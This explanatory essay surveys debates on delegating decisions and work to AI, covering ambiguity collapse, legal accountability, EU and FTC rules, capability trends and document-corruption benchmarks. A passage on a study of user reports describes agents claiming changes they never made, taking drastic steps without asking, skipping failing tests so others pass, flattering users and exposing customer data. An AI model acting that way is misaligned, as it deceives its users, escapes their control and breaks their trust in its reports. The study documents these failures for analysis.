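Checking does not help when people disagree about what to check for. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model given a term that can legitimately be interpreted in several ways may settle on one, bypassing the discussion and argument people would normally use to decide. The paper calls this *ambiguity collapse*. The term may have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or it may have one meaning with no sharp boundary, like "tall". Words with one clearly correct sense in context do not count.

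Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the word's ordinary meaning. Its answer was that the installation could be landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Much of the criticism of this practice concerns whether a model can reliably find the right meaning, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there is a single right meaning.

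They also discuss a manager who asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified", a word that could refer to productivity, team cohesion or leadership. Suppose that there are three applicants, with these invented scores out of 10:

| Applicant | Productivity | Team cohesion | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Each applicant is the most qualified in one sense. Let *w* be productivity's weight, with the rest split equally between the other two qualities. Asha's overall score is then 9*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*), or 4.5 + 4.5*w*, and Ben's is 6*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*), or 7.5 − 1.5*w*. Asha comes first if *w* is above 0.5, and Ben if it is below. Carla can come first only if leadership counts for more than team cohesion.

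Even a model that measured all nine scores perfectly could not work out the weighting *w* from the applicants' CVs, because *w* depends on what the employer wants. If the model simply names Ben, it has in effect chosen a weighting, and the manager may not realise that there was a choice to make.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sort the possible harms into three levels:

- **Process.** The manager never works out what the team needs, and so gets no practice at such decisions. The power to say what "qualified" means passes from the employer to the companies that build and deploy the model.
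- **Output.** The manager does not see the case for Asha or Carla, and adopts the model's criterion in the belief that it is neutral.
- **Ecosystem.** If many employers use the same model, its idea of "qualified" can become the standard one. Applicants whom it undervalues may then lose out everywhere, and people may become less willing to leave such questions open.

Defining "qualified" in advance would solve only part of the problem. An employer can specify that it means having leadership experience, but someone still has to decide whether running a school play counts.

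A hiring committee also ends up with one name, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why a model's choice is different. Models are cheap and always available, so people bring all kinds of questions to the same system, and its way of interpreting them spreads. People may be more likely to treat a model's answer as final and another person's as something to think about. And institutions usually settle meanings through recognised procedures, with identifiable authors whom others can challenge.

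These reasons concern how people use models, and none depends on what a model is. An employer could publish the weights, make a named manager responsible for them and let applicants appeal. An assistant could also leave the decision to the manager by answering that Asha is the best choice if productivity matters most, and otherwise Ben or Carla. Gur-Arieh and colleagues want developers to train models to respond roughly like this. They do not think ambiguity collapse is inevitable or always harmful.

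Making models more consistent would not satisfy Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They take disagreement between models about how to apply a principle such as acting for "humanity's benefit" as a sign that the principle has several reasonable readings. If every model agreed, the choice between those readings would be harder to notice.

### Inability, poor performance and lack of standing

Critics who want judgement to stay with people often combine three claims that each need different evidence: that models cannot judge, that they judge badly, and that they lack the standing to judge.

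Better performance could refute the claim that models judge badly, provided people agree on how to recognise a good judgement. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of a single legal case, shows how hard that agreement can be to reach. It concluded that GPT was a worse judge than the professionals, unless one thinks students are better judges than professionals. This conclusion depends on accepting the professionals as the standard. The study also covered only a few off-the-shelf models, so it is weak evidence about newer or specialised ones.

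No test score could refute the claim that models cannot judge, at least as its defenders understand it. Weizenbaum allowed that a computer's decisions might be correct, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that epistemia persists even when a model is accurate and well calibrated. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also argues that developers can configure a system to follow rules but cannot build one that is governed by norms. Evidence about how a system works could still undermine particular arguments for the claim, such as the one about metacognition. The remaining dispute is partly about what "judge" means, and a manager who only wants to know whether the shortlist is good does not need to settle it.

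The argument from standing is that judgement should stay with people because they can answer for it. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that when nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it. Fenoglio (2026) develops this idea in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that to commit oneself to a claim is to take a position among people who can demand reasons, impose sanctions and stop taking one's word. On this account, a model has no such position, and behaving intelligently would not give it one, just as knowing the law does not make someone a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems one.

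Responsibility for a model's output therefore has to fall on people, possibly many of them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a model's judgement as borrowed from those who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles, and concludes that its failures are theirs too. Judge Castel had a simpler task in *Mata v. Avianca*, because one lawyer had written the brief, another had signed it, and he could penalise both.

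The argument from standing is the hardest of the three to answer with a better model, but it rules out less than it seems to. Fenoglio says his account does not imply a restriction on using AI. If a judge adopts a model's draft and signs it, there is someone to appeal against and hold to account, whoever did the reasoning. To show that the judge must also do the thinking, critics need a further argument, such as Weizenbaum's about the effect on people or Gur-Arieh and colleagues' about the loss of deliberation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) add a practical argument in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warning that a person who lacks the time, information or incentive to contest a system's output may just rubber-stamp it.

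### Inconsistent judges and missing experts

Defenders of delegation reply that human judges are inconsistent too. This is a good answer to the claim that models judge badly, since a flawed model may still do better than the person it would replace. It is weaker against the argument from standing, because litigants can appeal an inconsistent judge's decisions.

Some inconsistency is also legitimate. Two managers who weigh productivity differently will choose different applicants without either making a mistake. A single model would remove that variety along with any carelessness. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, society can end up worse off even if the algorithm would make any one of them more accurate.

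Sometimes, though, human judgement is little better than a guess. Courts often have to ask what a reasonable person would have done, but they rarely measure what ordinary people think. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can approximate those opinions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a risk that such models will take over a role that belongs to juries and the public. That risk seems much smaller if a judge treats the output as one piece of evidence than if the output decides the case.

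The other main reply is that many people have no expert to ask. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can help where professionals are unavailable or too expensive, and can improve decisions people would otherwise make badly. They want to compare AI advice with whatever each person would otherwise have. For someone who would see no therapist or lawyer, keeping judgement with people may mean going without help. The 1960s proposal for computer therapy was also based on a shortage of professionals.

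Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people can question a doctor or lawyer, who is professionally accountable, whereas someone who relies on a model may have no recourse. They also say that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use, so nobody knows how often people let a model decide for them instead of asking it for information.

*Judge AI* suggests a compromise for the courts, in which AI would resolve low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, and human judges could review the results. This would widen access while keeping someone accountable, and it roughly follows Weizenbaum's distinction between calculation and judgement. But someone would have to decide which disputes are mechanical, and even a simple rule can require judgement, as when a park bans vehicles and an ambulance needs to enter.

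## The view that makers are responsible for what users assume

Delegating by measured performance and keeping judgement with people both rely on users to choose well. On another view, users often have little chance of doing so because the product and its advertising mislead them about what it is, so the companies that build and sell the systems should answer for the result instead. With their term *abuse*, Parasuraman and Riley already placed some of the blame for bad automation on designers and managers. The case looks stronger for chat assistants, since their makers control most of what a new user sees.

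### An empty box and a fluent voice

A pocket calculator's keys for digits and operations show users what it is for. In *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, Hoefer describes how designers traditionally knew exactly how their system worked and built an interface that helped users understand it too. An AI assistant's empty text box gives no such help. It accepts any request a person can put into words, and the answer usually looks equally finished whether or not the model does that kind of task well. Assistants refuse some requests, but often because the request is harmful rather than too hard, so users may take an answer as a sign that the task was suitable.

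Hoefer adds that designers no longer have a complete understanding of the system to pass on to users. Companies keep their training data secret, and even open models are very hard to interpret. A company can also replace the model behind an unchanged interface, so what users learned about the old one may no longer hold.

An assistant that replies in fluent sentences and calls itself "I" invites users to compare it with a person who knows the subject. Hoefer tested TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of someone's day into entries, with 18 people. One greeted it before asking for a change, and another thought of it as a "friendly, helpful little guy in the computer". These remarks show that some users think of software in human terms, but they don't show that this changes which tasks they hand over.

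Makers also have a commercial reason to leave the limits vague. In the arithmetic and calculus example, the mistaken user gave the stronger model 100 questions, while a well-informed one would have given it 75. A maker paid by the question would earn a third more from the mistaken user, who would be left with 25 wrong answers. This incentive is weaker when users pay a flat subscription, because extra questions then use computing power without bringing in more money, and disappointed users may leave. Even then, a product that seems to help with everything is easier to sell than one with a list of exceptions.

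Advertising can use the human generalization function too, since viewers generalize from a demonstration and the maker chooses which answers it shows.

Defenders of this view can add a practical argument that doesn't depend on bad motives. Each user would have to discover a system's failures by making mistakes, while the maker can test for them once and change the product for everybody. Even if users share the blame, it may be more efficient to put the duty on the maker.

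### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act ties many duties to what a system is for. Its current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", who is roughly the maker. Evidence of that intention includes instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials, so an advertisement can help define a system's legal purpose. The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from this purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

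These definitions work well for specialised products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs as a high-risk use, along with exam scoring and some credit scoring. CV-sorting software has one obvious purpose, so its maker can test it on applications and warn employers not to use its scores for other decisions, such as whom to dismiss.

The Act's definitions are hard to apply to a general-purpose system, which it describes as able to serve "a variety of purposes". If the maker presents an assistant as help with anything, hardly any request counts as misuse, because hardly any departs from the assistant's purpose. A lawyer who asked such an assistant for precedents would be using it as intended, even if it invented some of them. Under the Act, misuse depends on the purpose the maker declared, whereas Parasuraman and Riley define it as relying on a system too much.

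The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples or marketing promoted them. The draft, which the Commission published for consultation in May, is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

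Responsibility can also move to the user's employer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but an employee of one customer does so anyway. The employer may then have changed the system's purpose and taken on a provider's duties without realising it. Under the draft guidelines, much would depend on whether the rest of Microsoft's marketing was consistent with the ban.

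### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most duties that would help users understand a system's limits do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

| Duty | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | High-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
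| Human oversight | High-risk systems | Starts on the same dates |
| AI literacy | Staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf | In force, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Disclosure that a system is AI | Systems that interact directly with people | In force since 2 August 2026 |

The literacy duty used to require organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they now only have to take measures "to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. If Schwartz had worked in the EU under these rules, his firm would have had to give him some support, but OpenAI would have had to give it only to its own staff and others working on its behalf. The duty does not cover a household that uses an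 assistant for its budget.

The disclosure duty does apply to households, but a user can know that a system is AI, as Schwartz knew about ChatGPT, and still not know which tasks it can do.

One new rule does not depend only on the maker's declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the ban covers a system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", even if the maker never intended them. People usually make these images on purpose, so the rule does not concern mistaken beliefs. But legislators could apply the same test to such beliefs by asking whether a design makes people likely to rely on a system for work it does badly.

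### American cases on overstated capabilities

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought cases against companies over claims about their products. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether its chatbot drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and did not hire lawyers to check its quality. In a letter, the FTC described two other claims it considered false or misleading. One was that the service could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the customer's email address. The other concerned features that a general subscription did not include.

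The final order, which the commissioners approved unanimously in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence that it does. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

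The order makes the seller responsible for measuring performance. A customer has no practical way to test a robot lawyer against a human one, but the company selling it could have done so before choosing the slogan.

Lawyers use the term *AI-washing* for exaggerated claims about AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such cases since 2024. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had called its tool for detecting AI-written text highly accurate. That same month, according to DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025), the FTC accused Air AI of deceptively claiming that its tool could work autonomously and let buyers replace employees or avoid hiring them. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's 2026 settlement included an $18 million judgment, but that the company's operators will pay only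 $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

In the most recent of these cases, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told advertisers that an AI service called "Active Listening" picked up relevant conversations through smart devices. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the firms were reselling email lists. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders that require the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

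None of these four cases involved a general-purpose assistant, and all of them concerned specific claims that the agency could compare with the product or the seller's evidence. Someone who assumes that an assistant knows the law because of its text box and confident tone has no such claim to complain about.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would also cover less explicit promises. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told people, explicitly and implicitly, that their products try to give the best and most reliable answer, so a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them. The proposal covers hidden steering rather than ordinary mistakes, but it relies on the idea that marketing creates users' expectations. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National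 Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that choosing how a chatbot answers is a form of editing that the US Constitution protects.

### What makers cannot foresee or exclude

One argument against holding makers responsible is that they can't publish their systems' exact limits because they don't know them all. No company can list in advance every task that hundreds of millions of users will try. Testing a sample of tasks would not establish how well a system does on the rest, given how widely Ren and colleagues' results varied within a single dataset.

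Makers already exclude some uses in their terms of service, and a user who ignores the terms seems at least partly responsible. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut. A cautious company might respond by excluding all uses related to hiring, even harmless ones such as correcting the grammar of a job advertisement.

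Such restrictions also block correct answers. Suppose the maker of the stronger model in the maths example knew that it failed at some kind of calculus, but not which kind. If the maker limited the model to arithmetic, users would lose 25 right answers along with the 25 wrong ones.

Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce realistic customer reviews from very little input, and in 2024 the FTC went beyond banning false claims and barred the company from offering any such service. MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC withdrew the order a year later. An official said that condemning a service because of how people might use it was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty". Fake reviews involve ill intent, but the objection also applies to a tool that people might use badly in good faith. In the same announcement, quoted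 in JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*, the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

These objections are much stronger against requiring makers to restrict a product than against requiring them to describe it honestly. DoNotPay could keep selling its chatbot and had to stop making only the claims it could not support. A maker that cannot list every weakness can still publish those it has found and avoid calling its system an expert in fields where the maker has not tested it.

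### Evidence that products cause the false beliefs

Neither the legal definitions nor the FTC's settlements show whether users' mistakes come from the product, which is a factual question. Schwartz is a poor example for the makers' critics because he may have thought ChatGPT was a search engine before he opened it, although the product then seems to have confirmed his belief.

Hoefer's study also shows that people can carry over beliefs from other products. One participant spoke to TellTime in short, rigid statements because of experience with Apple's assistant Siri. Another, used to Zoom's automatic transcripts, assumed it was necessary to "speak like a computer". TellTime could generally handle long, rambling accounts, so these people were underusing it. The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience tended to be more trusting. Participants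 therefore held quite different beliefs about the same system, though a convenience sample of 18 is too small to establish a pattern.

A better test would keep the model the same and vary what surrounds it. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend a week with an ordinary assistant, with a version that shows its known limits, or with no assistant. Afterwards everyone would get the same set of tasks and the same plain interface, and could hand over whatever they liked. Suppose that the set includes finding legal citations, which the model does badly, with these invented results:

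| Group | Share who hand over the citation task |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% |
| Ordinary assistant | 40% |
| Assistant that shows its limits | 20% |

The ordinary product would have raised the share of people making the mistake from 30% to 40%, so it would account for a quarter of the mistakes. The other design would have halved the 40% to 20%. A maker may therefore be able to prevent many mistakes that its product did not cause. Whether it should have to is a moral and legal question that the experiment could not settle.

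A company could study the effects of an advertising campaign by withholding it from randomly chosen regions, then comparing what people there and elsewhere expect of the product and use it for. Finding no difference would count against the claim that the campaign misleads people. Outside researchers can build different interfaces around the same model, but they generally need the maker's cooperation to vary the real product or see which tasks users give it.

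## The view that people hand over too little

Supporters of a fourth view think that people mostly go wrong by keeping back work that an AI system would do well. They think this causes a larger loss than handing over the wrong tasks, but one that goes unrecorded. A lawyer who hands over the wrong task may end up in a court decision and then in Charlotin's database, but nobody tracks the briefs that took a week and could have taken a day.

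The best argument for this view is that out-of-date beliefs tend to underestimate AI systems. The systems mostly improve, so they can usually still do what they could before, and may have gained abilities without anyone noticing. A lawyer who gave up on chat assistants after *Mata v. Avianca* would have been right about ChatGPT's citations in 2023, but would now be missing assistants that can search real court records. The gap between what AI can do and what people hand it widens if they revise their beliefs slowly or find it an effort to explain a task.

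### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published in January, makes this case to governments. It defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. A companion statement, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), defines it as the gap between what the systems can do and the value people get from them. These gaps can differ in size, since someone may use an assistant all day and gain little.

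OpenAI measured how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It compared subscribers on the same paid plan, Plus, so that everyone had the same models and tools. Power users, those at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user and almost three times as many per message, so they seem to have asked harder questions as well as more of them. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user.

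Some monthly users of ChatGPT's version for large organisations had never tried its more advanced features: 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. OpenAI contrasts this with a test of 1,320 specialised work tasks, on which recent models matched industry experts about 70% of the time.

These figures show that people use the same product very differently, but not how much more a typical user could usefully do with it, because heavy users of anything use more of it than the median user. A library's keenest members may borrow seven times as many books as its typical member, even though the typical member knows what a library is for. OpenAI concedes that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't measure the most the tools could do. It also warns that people who pay $20 a month in a poorer country may be unusually intensive users, which may help explain why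 Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning.

OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI's figures do not show that the use caused the gain. People whose jobs suit the tools would probably use them more and save more time. The article also points out that OpenAI profits from greater use, and that the 19% may have no data to analyse.

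The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks low use is a sign of weak demand. If people open ChatGPT a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, he argues, it has not changed their lives. He calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that not enough people want the product as it is. But people who don't know what an assistant can do will also struggle to think of a use for it, so usage data alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

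### How quickly a belief goes out of date

The evaluation nonprofit METR provides better evidence that beliefs about AI go out of date quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

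The horizon, meaning the length of software task the best models can do, was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), so someone who formed a belief about the best models a year ago would now underestimate their horizon by that factor. OpenAI's January report assumed a doubling every seven months, which would imply a factor of only about three.

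Even specialists have trouble keeping up. In mid-January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. But November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, so she may have overcorrected. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks, and the margin of error on the March figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

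Staying with an older model can also slow people down. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

The horizon is a much weaker guide to what any particular person should hand over. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, and its results vary a good deal between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares agents with people new to a project, who are slower than someone who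 knows it well, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found the trend more reliable than the individual time horizons. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

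The gains are also smaller where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap would shrink an eight-hour horizon to about 15 minutes.

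### Documents that models edit repeatedly

Supporters of the overhang argument want people to move from asking questions to delegating whole pieces of work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens when people do this and nobody checks the result. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation.

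Having experts mark thousands of edited documents would be expensive, so the researchers used edits that a model can reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference is an error. The researchers chained ten such round trips together, for a total of 20 edits, and included some related but irrelevant documents to imitate a real workplace.

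A program written for each domain then compared the final document with the original. For recipes, it would ignore a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but heavily penalise a change to 800 g.

The three strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error |
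|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |

Severe errors, meaning drops of at least 10 percentage points in one round trip, caused more than 80% of the total loss, so the documents did not decay evenly. A user might see several flawless edits, conclude that the model is safe for this kind of work, and stop checking before it ruins part of the file. Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

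Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 passed in Python, but the best model passed in only 11 of the 52 domains. Someone who came to think highly of AI by programming with it would be wrong to expect it to handle a ledger as well. The overhang argument has the same weakness, because its evidence of rapid progress comes largely from software.

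The 25% figure describes a demanding case. Few people reorganise the same document 20 times without reading it, and the loss after two edits was about 5%. The models also had to write out the edited files themselves. Giving four of them tools for reading files and running code made the results about 6 points worse on average, but the researchers used a basic setup and say a better one might help. The test was otherwise easier than real work, with short documents and complete instructions. When GPT-5.4 edited documents of about 10,000 tokens, its final score fell to 59.9%.

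The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. But a test of newer models on different work suggests that problems remain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

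### What users report about agents

Some failures have little to do with the quality of the finished work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave while doing a task. Their October paper, *Babysitting AI Agents*, shares two authors with DELEGATE-52. They define an *agentic delegation failure* as a case where an agent doesn't do the work in the way the user expected, and they exclude cases where the agent simply wasn't capable enough.

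The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed categories from 120 posts they read themselves, then used a language model to look for missing categories and classify all the posts. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
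|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | The agent keeps running after it stops making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions | It ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports changes it never made | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | It takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
| Exposed information | It reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
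| Gaming the goal | It skips failing tests so that the rest pass | 1.9% |

The shares measure what people post about, mostly in programming communities, not how often agents fail. To learn more about how often they fail, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read about five kinds of failure. People were poor at recalling their own experience. Thirteen of the 16 who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked for an example at the start.

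Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. This is a problem for anyone who plans to delegate and watch for trouble, although the survey did not test whether people could spot the failures.

One result offers some support for the overhang argument. People who had not experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it 0.6 points more serious on a five-point scale than people who had experienced it, and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate again. Inexperience may make delegation look riskier than it is. But the difference could also arise because people who mind failures less delegate more, and so experience more of them.

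### Telling ignorance from a sound decision

One Reddit user in the study complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the job alone. That person may know exactly what the agent can do and still be right not to use it. Whether a task is worth handing over depends on the time saved, the time needed for checking and the cost of errors that the check misses. Measured in minutes, the expected gain is

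*S* − *C* − *e* · *m* · *L*.

Here *S* is the time saved after writing the instructions, *C* is the time spent checking, *e* is the chance of an error, *m* is the share of errors the check misses, and *L* is the loss from a missed error. For simplicity, correcting a caught error is assumed to take no time.

Suppose a charity's treasurer would save 55 minutes by having a model reorganise the ledger. The model makes an error 10% of the time, and a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later. Checking takes 20 minutes and misses one error in ten. With the check, the expected gain is 55 − 20 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 600 = 29 minutes. Without it, the expected gain is 55 − 0.1 × 600 = −5 minutes, so the treasurer should delegate the work and check it.

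Now take three treasurers who all keep the ledger to themselves. Each differs from this example in one way.

| What is different | Gain the treasurer expects | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the error rate is 70%, as it was with an older model | −7 | 29 |
| Can check the ledger only by redoing the work, which takes 60 minutes | −11 | −11 |
| Would lose a grant over a missed error, at a cost of 6,000 minutes | −25 | −25 |

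OpenAI's usage data would look the same for all three, but only the first is making a mistake. Telling them the true error rate would reveal the difference, because only the first would then hand over the ledger. The gain from delegating also depends on how many errors the check catches. If it missed six in ten, the 29-minute gain in the original example would become a one-minute loss. This is why failures that users cannot easily notice are such a strong reason not to delegate.

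A sound decision can also go out of date. The second and third treasurers would be wrong to keep doing the ledger by hand if a new model cut the error rate from 10% to 1%. The second could then skip the check and expect to gain 49 minutes, and the third could keep the check and expect to gain 29.

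## Where users' beliefs come from, and how far they decide what is delegated

Most of these views assume that people hand over the wrong tasks because they have the wrong beliefs about AI systems. If so, correcting those beliefs should lead people to delegate the right tasks. But people may also delegate to save effort or keep up with colleagues, and might continue even if their beliefs were accurate. The source of mistaken beliefs is also disputed. Critics of AI makers blame products and advertising, but people could also form these beliefs on their own by reasoning about a machine as they would about a person.

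### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume what is hard or easy for humans is also hard or easy for an AI system. They call this *human projection*, and argue that it is less reliable for AI systems than for people, among whom someone who cannot add 7 and 5 is unlikely to manage calculus.

The model starts with how people judge each other. A person's chance of succeeding at a task rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy. Designers of standardised tests make similar assumptions when they score students.

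Projection affects how people estimate a task's difficulty for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux write this estimate as

λ · δ(human) + (1 − λ) · δ(AI),

where λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. If a problem has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 treats it as a 50. Someone with a λ of 1 treats it as an 80, and ignores what the AI itself finds hard.

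According to the model, people with a λ of 1 end up giving an AI system either everything or nothing. Suppose a firm's staff solve 78% of its easy problems and 23% of its hard ones, while an AI system solves 66% of both. The firm should use the AI only for the hard problems. But a manager who tries this sees the AI do far better than the staff, concludes that it has more ability, and gives it the easy problems too, expecting it to be better at those as well. Another manager, who tries it only on easy problems, concludes that it has less ability than the staff and stops using it, so never learns that it is better at the hard ones.

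The first manager does learn that the AI is worse than the staff at easy problems. But this manager tries to explain both results with a single number, the AI's ability, and chooses the value that fits them best overall. If the AI's lead on hard problems is large enough, that value is still above the staff's ability, and the manager keeps using the AI for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that when a technology is improving, projection first delays its adoption and then leads people to use it for too much. Projection could therefore cause both disuse and misuse.

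### What people expected of ChatGPT's maths

To compare people's expectations with ChatGPT's actual performance, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test in August 2023. The results don't show how well current models do school maths. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult they tested. Its failure rate was about a fifth both on problems people found easy and on those they found hard.

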